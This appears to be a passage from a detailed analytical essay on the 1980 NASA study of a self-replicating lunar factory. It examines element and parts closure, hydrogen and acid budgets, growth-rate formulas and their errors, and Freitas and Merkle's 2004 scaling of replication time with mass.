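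The last few percent consist of elements that the soil contains in parts per million. If copper made up 1% of the factory, for example, each copy would need one ton of it. Lunar soil has 14.4 parts per million of copper, so the factory would have to process 75,000 tons of soil, an extraction ratio of about 750. At an extraction ratio of 14, it would get only 19 kg of copper. If copper were the only shortage, total closure would still be about 99%, even though the factory would have less than a fiftieth of the copper it needed for wiring and motors. The main weakness of measuring closure by mass is that a missing element counts only by its weight, not by how much of the factory stops working without it.

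The team concluded from the curves that it might be cheaper to stop at 90–95% closure and import the other 5–10% as vitamins, and that if a factory had to be fully closed, it should use elements abundant in the local soil. The earlier studies gave a similar range, 90–96%, but they estimated what particular production plants could achieve, while the team's range is advice about chemical elements.

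Neither of the two large ratios is very informative about a real factory, because a country also uses minerals for many things other than machinery, such as fertiliser and road salt. The ratios also depend heavily on the source of the material. For the same 84 elements extracted from asteroid rock, Freitas had earlier calculated a ratio of 26,800, nine times the lunar figure, and a replication time of 500 years.

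### How the team got down to 18 elements

In an appendix, *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, the team first listed the materials needed to build the factory: structural metals, ceramics and glass, materials for solar cells and chips, and iron for magnets. It then added the chemicals needed to extract these from the soil, checked whether the factory could make each one, and added whatever was missing. It repeated this check until the list stopped growing, at 18 elements, 12 minerals or types of mineral, and 11 further process chemicals.

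The HF acid process shows how the list of materials the factory needs grows. The process uses hydrofluoric acid to dissolve the minerals, then sodium to turn the resulting fluorides into metal. The fluorine comes from apatite, a rare phosphate mineral, and extracting it requires sulphuric acid. Sulphuric acid is normally made with a platinum or vanadium catalyst, but both metals are rare on the Moon. The team substituted iron oxide or ceramic powder, which work less well but are plentiful.

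Nitric acid required a bigger compromise. Industry also uses platinum to make it, so the team went back to a method from 1772 that passes nitrogen and oxygen through an electric spark. The yield is about 2.5% under ideal conditions, and avoiding platinum this way takes more electricity.

The list shows that a chemical plant can be closed with few elements if its designers accept worse processes. But the carbon dioxide laser that cuts and welds the LMF's parts also uses helium, which is not one of the 18 elements. The omission is harmless, because the team expected to recover about 40 kg of inert gases a year, mostly helium, and the laser needs only about a kilogram. Still, it shows how easily such a list can miss something, since the team said it was unaware of any significant omissions.

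### How solid is the ratio of 45?

The ratio of 45 may be mostly an assumption rather than a result. The team first chose a trial ratio of 40 as a middle value, since below 10 the soil would yield too little hydrogen, carbon, boron and chlorine, and above 100 the factory could not process the soil fast enough to copy itself in a year. At 40, a 100-ton factory handles 4,000 tons of soil a year, and the team calculated how much of each element this could yield.

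The appendix does not fully break down the LMF's composition. The only figures it gives for all 18 elements are these yields. The team calculated the nitrogen yield, 400 kg, from a rounded abundance of 100 parts per million and did not allow for losses. Taking this yield as the factory's requirement, with the more exact abundance and 93% recovery, gives a ratio of 45.1, as in the example above. The same calculation gives lower ratios for the other elements. The team probably used its list of what the soil could supply as its list of what the factory needed. If so, the ratio of 45 is the assumed 40, slightly corrected for the more exact abundance and for losses.

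The figure is still reasonable for nitrogen. The team estimated that the factory would need 300 kg of ammonia and 600 kg of nitric acid, which together contain about 380 kg of nitrogen. But the 93% recovery rate is optimistic. Judging by the titles that Freitas and Zachary cite for it, the rate comes from work on mining lunar ores and extracting oxygen and common metals such as aluminium and iron. Nitrogen is a trace gas that the solar wind has left in the soil grains, and the plant has to heat the soil to about 1,000°C to release it. If the plant recovered only half of the nitrogen, the ratio would rise from 45 to 84, and each copy would need 8,400 tons of soil.

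Heating 4,500 tons of soil a year, at roughly one megajoule per kilogram, would also take about 140 kilowatts of continuous power, a twelfth of the LMF's nominal power. Mirrors could supply that heat. Heating the soil for the US mix would take more than nine megawatts.

### Hydrogen, water and acid

The team regarded hydrogen as the one critical element. At a ratio of 40, the soil yields about 200 kg of it for each copy. Making the reagents would use all of this:

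| Use | Estimated need (kg of compound) | Share of the hydrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 700 | 39% |
| Ammonia | 300 | 27% |
| Sulphuric acid | 1,000 | 10% |
| Silane, for making chips | 100 | 6% |
| Nitric acid | 600 | 5% |
| Hydrofluoric acid | 190 | 5% |
| Phosphoric acid and sodium hydroxide | 200 | 3% |
| Leaks and other losses | | 5% |

The shares add up to exactly 100% before rounding, which suggests that the team adjusted at least one of them to fit the supply. The team warned that the figures depended heavily on its assumptions and that a major leak could seriously endanger the factory.

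The water budget is particularly tight. Setting the plaster for the casting robot's moulds takes 483 kg of the 700 kg, leaving 217 kg for everything else. The factory also has to suspend the soil in a liquid to sort it into minerals. If that liquid were water, mixed with an equal weight of soil, 4,000 tons of water would pass through the separators every year. The 5% allowance for losses is 10 kg of hydrogen, or 90 kg of water, so the factory would have to recover 99.998% of the water on each pass, in a vacuum. The team mentioned that other liquids might work but did not choose one.

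The acid budget assumes that most of the soil never touches the acid. The team scaled down a published design for an 823-ton acid plant, which holds 63 tons of hydrogen, fluorine and sodium, to 2.5 tons. A plant of that size would hold about 90 kg of fluorine and produce about 91 tons of material a year, which is roughly enough to build one copy of the factory but a small fraction of the 4,000 tons of soil the factory digs.

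However, the team estimated the mass of the whole chemical sector from the weight of plants that process all the soil they take in. By its figures, an acid-process plant handling 4,000 tons of soil a year would weigh 39 to 78 tons. Even at 39 tons, the plant would hold about 1.5 tons of fluorine, nearly four times the 400 kg that the soil could yield. The soil could therefore supply enough fluorine only if the factory sorted and heated most of it and dissolved very little.

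The team suggested several ways to handle a hydrogen shortage: use less hydrogen, process more soil, mine hydrogen-rich soil, take longer than a year to replicate, or import hydrogen. Importing looks the easiest. Even if all 200 kg were imported, it would be only 0.2% of the mass of a 100-ton copy, so the LMF would still be 99.8% closed by mass.

### Could the factory make its own parts?

A factory can have every chemical element it needs and still be unable to make some of its parts, such as ball bearings. The team had no parts list, so it could not prove parts closure, meaning that the factory could make all its own parts. It wrote in *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* that a rigorous demonstration was beyond the scope of the study.

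The team made a plausibility argument instead. Complicated machines on Earth consist largely of the same kinds of part, and the team listed two dozen, including bolts, nuts, pulleys, shafts, beams, wires, springs, seals, pipes and hoses. It assumed that machines built for the Moon would use the same kinds. If casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining could make all of them, that would be a reason to think the factory could make all its parts. The team did not match each kind of part to a process that could make it.

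Many of the matches are easy. A casting robot can make pulleys, cranks, wheels, plates and beams, and the laser can cut wire from aluminium sheet. Other items are harder:

- Gaskets, seals and hoses usually have to be flexible, and none of the four processes makes rubber or plastic. The closest substitute is woven basalt fibre. Plastic would also compete for hydrogen: 100 kg of polyethylene contains about 14 kg, more than the factory's whole allowance for losses.
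- Springs need metal that can bend repeatedly without breaking. The team mentioned that some parts might need heat treatment after machining, but it did not describe equipment for it.
- Bearings need an accuracy of a few thousandths of a millimetre. Plaster casting is accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre on small parts, and the laser to about a hundredth of a millimetre per centimetre. The team itself included ball bearings among the likely vitamins.

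Seals matter most in the chemical plant. The team counted 111 connections in the acid system alone, each with at least one valve. Hydrofluoric acid attacks ordinary pipes and vessels, so the team proposed making them from special carbon steel or lining them with wax or plastic.

The list also lacks lenses, electrodes, sensors, solar cells and chips, the parts that make a factory more than a collection of simple machines. Critics often described the very accurate mirrors that a laser needs as an obstacle to making lasers automatically. The team had a good answer from a colleague named Nazemetz, who pointed out that a laser is accurate enough to finish the mirrors for another laser from rough blanks. Parts closure needs arguments like this, in which a particular machine makes a particular part of its own copy. The team gave few others, and conceded in its discussion of lasers that it could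 not yet settle the questions of parts and assembly.

The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that the factory has only 1,000 kinds of part. In the 1970s, the machinery firm Ingersoll-Rand had a computer-controlled line of six machine tools that could make about 500 different parts, mainly for hoists and winches. Under that assumption, the LMF would need only twice as many kinds for its mining robots, furnaces, acid plant, lasers and assembly robots combined. More kinds would add little weight, since even with 10,000 kinds of part at 0.1 kg each, the library of patterns would weigh one ton. But each additional kind needs a design, a way to make it and a way to check it, and is one more part the factory might not be able to make itself.

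### Closing the gaps one at a time

The team did propose a way to demonstrate what it had only argued was plausible. The chapter's *Feasibility* section combines the three tests of closure with the eleven factory functions to make a design procedure of 33 questions. The procedure starts with assembly and works back to mining, then covers supporting functions such as transport and repair.

After each "no", the designer usually adds a machine and then has to ask the same questions about it. For example, the casting robot cannot finish parts finely enough, so the designer adds a laser. The laser needs carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium. Nothing else in the factory uses helium, so the designer adds equipment to separate it from the gases that come out of the heated soil. This supplies enough helium fast enough, so the designer can stop there unless the separating equipment needs something new.

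When every answer is "yes", the designer repeats the procedure to remove excess capacity, which the team called overclosure. For example, a machine that the factory uses for an hour a year might meet every closure requirement and still not be worth copying.

The team called the procedure workable in theory but cumbersome, and did not apply it to the parts of the LMF. The closest it came was the search for the 18 elements, which addressed only whether the factory could make each material. In the end, the team concluded that complete closure was achievable in principle and that partial closure might be more practical in the near term.

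### The chip plant

The argument is weakest on electronics, which the team left out. The team's appendix on parts covers only what they called bulk fabrication and refers readers elsewhere for chips. The same appendix puts the chip plant's mass at 7,000 kg and its power at about 20 kilowatts, based on a personal communication. The seed's mass table lists only 3,000 kg for the plant, and the team did not explain the difference.

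Neither figure would change the mass of the seed much. At an output of 100 tons a year, making a 7-ton chip plant adds less than a month to the replication time. It is less clear whether the factory could build one. Its four processes, chosen for castings, sheet, thread and cut metal, would have to produce the plant's optics, furnaces and vacuum equipment, which the two dozen kinds of part don't cover. The plant would also need extremely pure silicon, which the team expected existing refining methods to provide, though it had not investigated them thoroughly. The soil supplies enough raw material, since the 4 kg of boron it yields in a year is enough for at least a ton of chips.

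Friedman objected that a chip plant is too heavy for what it makes. As a rough calculation, suppose each copy of the factory needs 100 kg of chips. A 7-ton plant weighs as much as the chips for 70 copies, so shipping it would save no weight until the factory had doubled about six times. If each copy needs only 10 kg, the plant has to supply 700 copies, which takes more than nine doublings. Until then, the factory would also use up to 7% of its output to copy the chip plant. Full closure therefore looks like a poor design goal for a seed, even if it were possible.

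Freitas and Merkle accept the objection for large machines but not for molecular ones. They compare the chip-making machine, which weighs 35,000 times as much as one chip, with a robot arm that the nanotechnology theorist K. Eric Drexler designed on paper. The arm has about 4 million atoms in some 50 parts, so it is only about 50 times as heavy as an average part. The chip-making machine would take about 24 days to make its own weight in chips, at one chip a minute. The arm, placing a million atoms a second, would take four seconds to place as many atoms as it contains.

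The reply doesn't apply to the lunar factory, which is made of large machines. The comparison is also uneven because the arm makes a piece of another arm, while a chip-making machine makes only a tiny part of another such machine, and the rest of the factory has to make the other several tons. Freitas and Merkle's figures also leave out whatever supplies the arm with atoms and instructions, which a self-replicating system would have to copy too.

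## How long would it take to grow from one seed to a large industry?

According to the NASA team's growth table, a 100-ton seed would grow within twenty calendar years of landing into a factory making either 51,200 or 1.24 million tons a year, depending on how the machines share the work of building more machines. For both figures, the team assumed a replication time of one working year.

### Two growth laws

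Suppose first that each unit builds its own copy without help. The seed spends one working year setting itself up, and after that the number of units doubles every year. Reaching N units takes log₂ N doublings, so the elapsed time in working years is

T = 1 + log₂ N.

Reaching 512 units takes nine doublings plus the set-up year, or ten working years.

Now suppose that all the finished units work together on the next one. One unit needs a year to make 100 tons of machinery, so N units need only 1/N of a year. The team wrote the total time as

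T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

When N is large, this sum is close to the natural logarithm of N plus 0.577, so N is about e^(T − 0.577). Each further working year therefore multiplies the number of units by e, or about 2.72, instead of by 2, and the doubling time falls from one working year to 0.69. Similarly, a savings account paying 100% annual interest doubles in a year if the bank adds the interest once, at the end, but grows 2.72-fold if the bank adds it continuously.

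*Feasibility* bases its most striking claims on the second law. According to the paper, output could reach about a million tons a year "in just 10 years", and in 18 years it could exceed 4 billion tons, roughly what all human industry produced at the time. These are working years, equal to 20 and 36 calendar years. For the later date, the paper's table gives 3.7 billion tons under the second law and 13 million under the first, about 280 times less.

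The formulas in the text also contain two mistakes. One is in the formula for annual output, which Freitas and Gilbreath give as 100 log₂ N tons. For 512 units that is 900 tons, but their table has 51,200. The table is right, because if each unit makes 100 tons a year, N units make 100N.

The other mistake is that the sum for cooperating units is a year short. The seed needs a year to set itself up and then another year, working alone, to build the second unit. The sum has only one term equal to 1, which implies either that the set-up takes no time or that the second unit takes half a year, which would need two seeds. Adding the missing year moves that column of the table down by one row, so there are 4,550 units after 20 calendar years instead of 12,367.

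The table below compares these cases with a slower one, in which every copy needs a year of set-up before it can build anything. The unit counts and outputs in the first two rows are the team's. The other figures are calculated from the same seed.

| How the units build | Units after 20 calendar years | Output (tons a year) | Calendar years to reach a million tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit alone, and the copy starts at once | 512 | 51,200 | 29 |
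| All units together, as the team calculated it | 12,367 | 1,236,700 | 20 |
| All units together, with the missing year restored | 4,550 | 455,000 | 22 |
| Each unit alone, and the copy needs a set-up year | 55 | 5,500 | 42 |

Full cooperation gives the same growth rate as having every new machine start work as soon as it is ready, without waiting for the rest of a 100-ton set. This is easier to imagine than 12,367 units finishing the next 100-ton copy in 42 minutes, which sounds implausible. The LMF could come fairly close to putting each machine to work immediately, because it is a single disk that grows at its edge. It would need to grow all its sectors in step, since an extra furnace is no use without extra soil to feed it. Von Tiesenhausen's separate factories could not do this, because each one is useless until the constructor has finished it. The LMF would therefore probably fall between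 the first and third rows, provided that its set-up happens only once.

The replication time matters much more than the size of the seed. Landing two seeds instead of one saves one doubling, or two calendar years, and landing ten saves less than seven years. A longer replication time lengthens every doubling. The team's mass estimates range from 63 to 146 tons, which implies a replication time of 0.63 to 1.46 working years. Over that range, growing to a million tons a year would take between 19 and 41 calendar years if each unit works alone.

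The conversion to calendar years reflects a design choice. *LMF Solar Canopy Power Supply*, an appendix on the power system, confirms that the conversion is needed because of the lunar night. The team listed nuclear plants, batteries, flywheels and power beamed from orbit as possible remedies but did not explore them in depth. If one of them added nothing to the factory's mass, all the calendar times above would halve and "just 10 years" would be about right. Batteries would add far too much mass. Supplying 1.7 megawatts through a two-week night takes about 600 megawatt-hours, and lithium batteries storing 200 watt-hours per kilogram would weigh 3,000 tons, thirty times as much as the seed.

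All these figures also assume that the factory makes nothing for anyone else while it grows. The team recommended growing first and producing for others afterwards. If the factory gave half its output to customers from the start, its growth rate would halve. Over the nine working years after set-up, cooperating units would multiply about 90-fold instead of several thousand-fold.

### Earlier and faster estimates

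Others had made growth estimates before the summer study. In June 1979, NASA's Advisory Council held a workshop at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, where a group on remotely operated machines chose the test case of making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, enough for satellites generating 500 gigawatts. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group estimated that a 100-ton plant would need 6,000 years to do this if it could not copy itself, and less than 20 if it could. The group put the initial investment at $1 billion.

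The 6,000-year figure implies that the plant makes about 167 tons of cells a year, or 1.7 times its own mass. At that rate of output, a factory would meet the 20-year target if it doubled every eighteen months. It would grow for about 17 years, to some 2,800 units, and then spend two years making only cells. The estimate therefore does not require very fast replication, but it generously assumes that a factory that can copy itself is as good at making solar cells as a plant that does nothing else.

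The comparison makes the alternative look worse than it is, since nobody would wait 6,000 years for one plant. Landing 300 plants would do the job in 20 years, so the choice is between landing 100 tons and landing 30,000 tons. The smaller landing would still greatly reduce the mass to be launched, and with it the cost of the rockets.

That September, Frosch took up the idea in his speech to the Commonwealth Club of San Francisco, crediting it to the physicist Freeman Dyson. He said that 100 tons of machinery on the Moon could, after 20 years of reproduction, match an industry able to make 20 billion pounds of aluminium a year, or about 9 million metric tons. If each unit makes 100 tons a year, that would require some 91,000 units, or between 16 and 17 doublings, one every 15 months. In the team's table, drawn up a year later, output reaches 9 million tons after 24 calendar years if all units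 cooperate and after about 35 if they do not. The comparison is rough, because Frosch chose aluminium for the energy it takes to extract, and a ton of robots is harder to make than a ton of metal.

The fastest estimates came from the Space Studies Institute, which the physicist Gerard O'Neill founded in 1978. Its workshops considered lunar factories of 15 to 107 tons that would double every 90 days, about an eighth of the LMF's two calendar years. At that rate, a factory would grow a thousandfold in two and a half years. O'Neill, as quoted by Freitas and Merkle, put the cost at "considerably less than $10 billion".

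O'Neill got this speed by requiring less self-sufficiency than the LMF, which was supposed to make all its own parts without people. His factories would make only their own heavy, repetitive components and import the light, complicated ones. People on Earth would steer them by radio and video link, and the workshop considered an on-site human repairer indispensable. O'Neill wrote in 1990 that 100% self-replication was not cost-effective.

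O'Neill's 1990 plan for this simpler kind of factory starts with less than 50 tons of equipment: a processing plant and a general workshop on the Moon, the same pair in space, and a mass driver, an electromagnetic launcher that throws lunar material into orbit. Seven doublings would turn this into 128 sets, which would process 100,000 tons of lunar material a year into finished structures. Each set would handle about 780 tons a year, roughly 16 times its own mass, whereas the LMF produces its own mass once a year. O'Neill's doubling time of "as short as two months" is plausible only if the machines are as easy to make as the structures they produce, but a workshop's lathes and motors are much harder to make than beams.

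### What imports do to growth

A partially closed factory starts faster but has to keep importing as it grows. None of the studies above calculates how those imports affect the growth curve. The following is simple arithmetic for a 100-ton seed that is 95% closed by mass.

Ten doublings take the factory from 100 tons to 102,400. Earth supplied 5% of the 102,300 tons of new machinery, or about 5,100 tons, roughly 50 times the mass of the seed. A non-replicating industry of the same size would need all 102,400 tons shipped from Earth, so the factory still cuts the freight about 20-fold.

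The timing of the imports is a bigger problem than the total, because imports have to grow as fast as the factory. Half of them, about 2,560 tons, arrive during the tenth doubling. At four Apollo missions per 100 tons, that doubling needs about 100 landings in two calendar years, or one a week, and the eleventh needs two a week.

If rockets instead deliver a fixed 100 tons of parts each working year, a factory with 95% closure can build at most 2,000 tons of new machinery a year. The factory doubles normally until it has 20 units, a little over five working years after landing. From then on it adds 20 units a year, so growth is linear. After ten working years it has about 114 units instead of 512. Reaching the 10,000 units needed for a million tons a year would take another five centuries of working time.

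Higher closure raises this ceiling. At 99.5%, the same freight supports ten times as much new machinery, which allows a little over three more doublings before growth turns linear. Each further tenfold cut in the import share adds the same number of doublings but is probably harder to achieve than the one before, since the remaining imports are parts like chips and precision bearings. A planner with a fixed number of rockets should therefore want closure to rise as the factory grows, an idea that the planetary physicist Philip Metzger later built into a bootstrapping model of lunar industry.

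### Running out of room

Growth also slows when units block each other. Two other participants in the summer study, Taneja and Walsh, considered identical units packed together on a flat surface, each placing copies against its free sides. Freitas and Merkle quote their result that growth stays exponential for three generations if the units are triangles, four if they are squares and five if they are hexagons. A hexagon has six sides, but its neighbours block the last one before it can place a copy there. Once exponential growth ends, only the units on the boundary can replicate. The boundary grows with the square root of the number of units, so the total grows only with the square of time.

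For one arrangement of squares, the number of units after n replication cycles is 2n² − 6n + 8. This gives 16 units after four cycles, the same as doubling, but 28 instead of 32 after five. After nine cycles, or 20 calendar years including set-up, there are 116 units instead of 512. Reaching the 10,000 units needed to produce a million tons a year would take 72 cycles, or nearly 150 years.

The team thought the LMF could avoid this because materials could pass through the factory to reach enclosed units, and the machines there could go on making parts for others to assemble at the edge. The design sets aside a wedge-shaped road in each half of the disk. According to *LMF Mining Robots*, each wedge is 5 degrees wide, which gives an entrance about 5 metres across at the rim of the seed. The road's area grows in proportion to the disk's, so the interior is never cut off.

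The entrances look wide enough for the mining robots. With 512 units, the disk is about 2.7 kilometres across and each entrance is about 110 metres wide. Each unit uses about 4,000 tons of soil per working year, and a mining robot carries about 1.8 tons, so roughly one robot would pass through each entrance every minute.

Growing transport distances are harder to design around. After nine doublings, the disk is about 23 times as wide as the seed, and the average load inside it travels about 23 times as far. The seed has one ton of transport vehicles. If those were fully busy from the start and loads kept crossing the whole disk, each unit would eventually need about 23 tons of vehicles, which would add more than a fifth to the mass the factory has to copy. The team did allow for growth outside the platform, sizing the mining robots for a round trip of 40 kilometres. That is enough until the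 disk reaches a radius of 20 kilometres, at about 110,000 units and 11 million tons a year. The 3.7 billion tons a year in the team's table would need a disk some 730 kilometres across.

Spreading the factory out avoids long hauls, and Freitas and Merkle point out that starting from many well-separated places postpones the slowdown. But each seed the LMF sent out would have to spend a working year unpacking and paving its own platform. If every copy were sent out this way, growth would follow the last row of the table, with 55 units after 20 calendar years instead of 512. A sensible plan would send seeds out rarely, after each disk had grown large.

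The size of the Moon sets a final limit, since about 3 billion seed platforms would cover it. As any population approaches the most its surroundings can support, its growth falls towards zero and its growth curve levels off into an S shape. Under the team's faster growth law, the factory would still occupy less than a tenth of the surface after 40 calendar years, so crowding and freight would slow growth long before land ran out.

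### The years before the first seed

All of these clocks start when a working seed lands. The team also estimated how long it would take to develop one, and set out four phases of demonstration on Earth:

- In Phase A, a robot builds a copy of itself from ready-made parts, and the copy builds another. The team called the second round the Fertility Test.
- In Phase B, the robots get extra parts and use them to assemble useful products as well.
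- In Phase C, they get only bars, sheets and ingots and have to make every part, including the parts of the machines that make parts.
- In Phase D, they get only ore and soil.

The chapter's *Realization* section describes the first step. Robot 1 takes the pieces of Robot 2 from a parts store, assembles the base, the computer and then the arms, and plugs in the power cord. It copies its software to a blank diskette, puts the diskette into the new computer and pushes the start button. The team chose a diskette over a cable link between the computers because it wanted observers to see a parent and a separate offspring. The robots could also take each other apart, so that the demonstration could be repeated for new visitors.

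The estimate of five years and $5–50 million covers only this first step, which is by far the easiest. Robot 1, like von Neumann's machine in its lake, works with parts that are already made. Closure of parts becomes a practical problem in Phase C and closure of materials in Phase D, and the team expected each to be much harder than what came before. For the whole programme, *Realization* has a chart that runs over 20 years and ends in operational readiness, but it gives no reasons for the durations shown.

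If NASA had started in 1981 and kept to the chart, a seed could have landed in about 2001. With the growth times above, output would have reached a million tons a year in about 2023 if all units cooperated, or about 2030 if each worked alone. Development would take about as long as growth in the first case and about two-thirds as long in the second. With O'Neill's 90-day doubling, growth would take little more than three years, so nearly all of the total time would pass before the landing. Forecasts that assume faster replication therefore depend more on the development time, which has been analyzed the least.

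Forecasters of the period disagreed about how long development would take. Frosch said in 1979 that the technology was "presently available" and that development could take "a decade or so". The team wrote a year later that the LMF needed machine intelligence beyond the state of the art, though not beyond what it expected in "two or three decades". W. D. Carrier, whose strip-mining plan the team adapted, doubted that a front loader could run automatically, because digging involves too many variables. The team disagreed and estimated that the robot's software would need about 500 megabits (60 megabytes) of memory. Ordinary computers passed that size long ago, so memory was not what held such robots back.

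O'Neill gave the most specific dates. In 1984, he said his institute would publish plans for a space programme with self-replicating factories within about four years. Freitas and Merkle record a claim that those plans never appeared, though the institute points to a systems study it ran in 1988. In 1990, O'Neill said it was realistic to expect partly self-replicating pilot plants on the Moon and in space by 2000, and the full 100,000 tons a year between 2002 and 2005, but no such plant exists in either place.

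Lack of money explains part of this. Frosch left NASA when the administration changed in 1981, and his successors chose not to fund the team's plan. Von Tiesenhausen submitted a formal proposal for a new study of replicating systems and closure, but nothing seems to have come of it. Charles Rosen, a robotics pioneer, had called the team's lunar factory paper one of the most important at a 1981 conference. He tried to interest the National Science Foundation, without success. In June 1983, Frosch wrote to Freitas that he knew of "no one now working seriously" on the subject.

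Nobody funded the programme, so the lack of results does not by itself refute the forecast of what it could achieve with funding. But the team also expected robots to start producing robots on Earth for ordinary commercial reasons, because each generation would make the next one cheaper, and that incentive did not depend on NASA's budget. No company has reached Phase D in more than forty years, which suggests that the development estimates were too short even for a funded programme, though it cannot show by how much.

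A lack of money was not always the obstacle, either. By 1996, the board of O'Neill's institute had approved a "Quest for Self-Replicating Systems" as a project worth supporting, but as of 2003 it had not found a research proposal that met its criteria.

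## What did Freitas and Merkle's survey conclude about size and replication time?

The growth estimates of 1979 to 1990 all start from an assumed replication time. In 2004, Freitas and Merkle proposed predicting it from a replicator's mass, using living things as a guide. They concluded that large replicators would need months or years to copy themselves, too long to be profitable, while microscopic ones might need only minutes. Their data don't fully support this, because the designs they cite as close to the trend differ from it by factors of three to ten, and most of those figures are design assumptions.

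### What the book covers

The book is mainly about physical machines that copy themselves, with briefer coverage of self-copying software and mathematical models. Its examples range from mechanical toys of the 1950s through the NASA factory to molecular machines that have been designed but not built, and include natural replicators such as viroids (tiny infectious strands of RNA). The computer scientist Sipper (2005), in *Book Review*, counted 3,278 references and called the work definitive. The book also reflects Freitas and Merkle's own views, since its last chapter gives reasons for building replicators at the molecular scale and an appendix develops their design for one.

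Freitas and Merkle first sort manufacturing systems by what they can make. Today's factories make products but not copies of themselves, viruses make only copies of themselves, and a useful self-replicating factory would make both. They then list 137 properties in which replicators can differ, such as where a replicator gets its instructions and energy, and group them into 12 dimensions. They estimate that these properties can be combined into more than 10⁷⁰ kinds of replicator.

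The list is a checklist for designers and gives no rule for how any choice affects speed, though a few of the properties clearly affect it. One is the point at which an unfinished copy starts helping to build others. Another is how many replicators cooperate on each copy, which is the only difference between the NASA team's two growth laws. Freitas and Merkle also ask whether a replicator copies itself directly or builds a large factory first, a strategy Freitas had worked out for an interstellar probe in 1980.

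### A line through 126 species

The book's central chart plots replication time against mass for 126 species, from viruses and bacteria to mammals and trees, and for nine machines that engineers had built or proposed. The masses span nearly 20 orders of magnitude. Freitas and Merkle draw this line through the points:

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

Here t is the replication time in seconds and M is the mass in kilograms. For a bacterium of 10⁻¹⁵ kg, the formula gives 53 minutes, which is about right. Replication time rises slowly with mass, so a replicator 10,000 times heavier takes only ten times as long.

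The chart's points measure replication time in different ways. In the appendix, Freitas and Merkle explain that the time for bacteria is the interval between cell divisions, and for trees it is the time to first flowering. For mammals and birds they used gestation time. Many of the mammal figures come from *Sleep in Mammals* (Allison and Cicchetti, 1976), a sleep study that also recorded body weight and gestation time for 62 species. If the chart includes all of them, they make up about half of its species.

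Gestation time is a poor match for a factory's replication time. A human pregnancy lasts nine months and produces a baby with about a twentieth of its mother's mass. At that rate, a factory would have a replication time of 15 years. The book defines replication time as generation time, and the theory it cites for the quarter-power law is about the age at which an animal first reproduces. If the chart used that age for mammals and birds, the line would be higher at the heavy end, where the factories are, and most of the machine designs would look even faster for their size.

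### Why larger replicators should be slower

The quarter power in biology comes from how animals use energy. An animal's energy use rises with roughly the three-quarter power of its mass, so a large animal uses less per kilogram than a small one. If the tissue it has to build is proportional to its mass M and its energy supply is proportional to M^(3/4), the time it needs is proportional to M/M^(3/4) = M^(1/4). The book adopts the usual explanation for the three-quarter power, which is that blood vessels and similar branching networks limit how fast supplies can reach the tissues.

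Machines have no such networks, and Freitas and Merkle expected a machine's replication time to rise in proportion to the cube root of its mass. A robot arm half as long can move its tip at the same speed, but the tip has only half as far to go, so each operation takes half the time. Time is therefore proportional to length, and length is proportional to the cube root of mass.

The same law holds for *convergent assembly*, in which many small machines make small parts and pass them to fewer, larger machines. Adding a final stage twice the size of the previous one makes the whole system eight times as heavy but only quadruples its output. The system therefore takes twice as long to produce its own mass, so replication time grows as the cube root of mass. Freitas and Merkle report an analysis by the nanotechnology theorist J. Storrs Hall, who found that a convergent system could match the biological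 law if its length and width scaled differently, as they do in branching pipes. Hall cautioned that nobody yet knew whether real assembly machinery could work that way.

A thousandfold increase in mass multiplies replication time by 5.6 under the biological law and by 10 under the mechanical law. Both laws describe a single machine that gets bigger. A factory made of many fixed-size machines would not obviously follow either, just as a colony of bacteria does not double more slowly because it is larger. The NASA team's sizing rule, in which output is proportional to mass, also makes replication time independent of size.

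### Do the machines fit the line?

Freitas and Merkle write that three of the machine designs "all lie close to" the trendline: the NASA factory, the interstellar probe and the auxons, 20 kg machines that Lackner and Wendt proposed. They give the mass and replication time of each, so readers can check the claim against the formula.

| Design | Mass | Stated time (years) | Time from the formula (years) | Difference |
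|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxon | 20 kg | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3 times faster than the line |
| NASA lunar factory | 100 tons | 1 | 10 | 10 times faster |
| Probe's seed | 443 tons | 53.7 | 14.6 | 3.7 times slower |

On the line, a machine that replicates in one year weighs about 10 kg, but the NASA factory weighs 100 tons. Its replication time is about a tenth of what the line gives for that mass. Counting the factory's working year as two calendar years only halves the gap. A tenfold difference is large for this chart, because replication time rises only about 100,000-fold over the line's whole length.

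Freitas and Merkle use "close" loosely, as their description of another point shows. The "solid printers" of the period, forerunners of today's 3D printers, weighed 200–500 kg and had an "effective" replication time of one to three months, presumably the time to print their own weight. The book puts them about an order of magnitude below the trendline. The NASA factory is just as far below it.

The replication times of the probe and the lunar factory differ from each other even more than they differ from the line. Freitas designed both within about a year. The probe's seed is 4.4 times as heavy, so it should take about 1.5 times as long to replicate under the biological law, or 1.6 times as long under the mechanical one. Its stated time is 54 times as long, so something other than size must account for nearly all of the gap.

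Freitas and Merkle partly concede this, writing that replication time also depends on a machine's complexity, the number and size of its parts, how much it must make from raw material and how much of its control it can leave to outside systems. A LEGO robot that assembled copies of itself from ready-made modules was far faster than its mass would suggest, which they attribute to its simplicity. They also say that researchers had yet to establish how replication time scales for machines, and that biology could serve as a benchmark in the meantime.

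Of the machines the book names when discussing the chart, only the LEGO robot and the printers exist, and neither copies itself from raw materials. The others are designs, so how well they fit the line is mostly evidence of what their designers assumed.

### What the interstellar probe copies in 54 years

The probe's 53.7 years is the time its seed takes to double in mass. The probe itself takes about a thousand years to copy.

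Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, started from Project Daedalus, a design by the British Interplanetary Society for an unmanned craft that would fly past Barnard's star. His version would brake and stop there, after a flight of about 51 years, and go into orbit around a small moon of a giant planet like Jupiter. Reproduction then has two phases:

1. The probe lands a 443-ton seed on the moon. Over 500 years, the seed grows into a factory of 346,000 tons by building more machines of the kinds it already contains.
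2. The factory stops growing and rearranges its modules. Over another 500 years, it builds one new probe of 10.7 million tons. About 10.1 million tons of this is fusion fuel, which balloon-borne plants extract from the planet's atmosphere.

The growth in the first phase is 9.6 doublings, or one every 52 years. Freitas and Merkle give 53.7 years, apparently because they rounded the growth rate to 1.3% a year and compounded it annually. Their chart therefore plots the seed's mass and doubling time under the name of the probe. They also give the finished probe's dry mass as 107,000 tons, but the 1980 paper gives 560,000 tons. In that paper, 107,000 tons is the mass of the probe without its launch stage but with the fuel in its upper stages.

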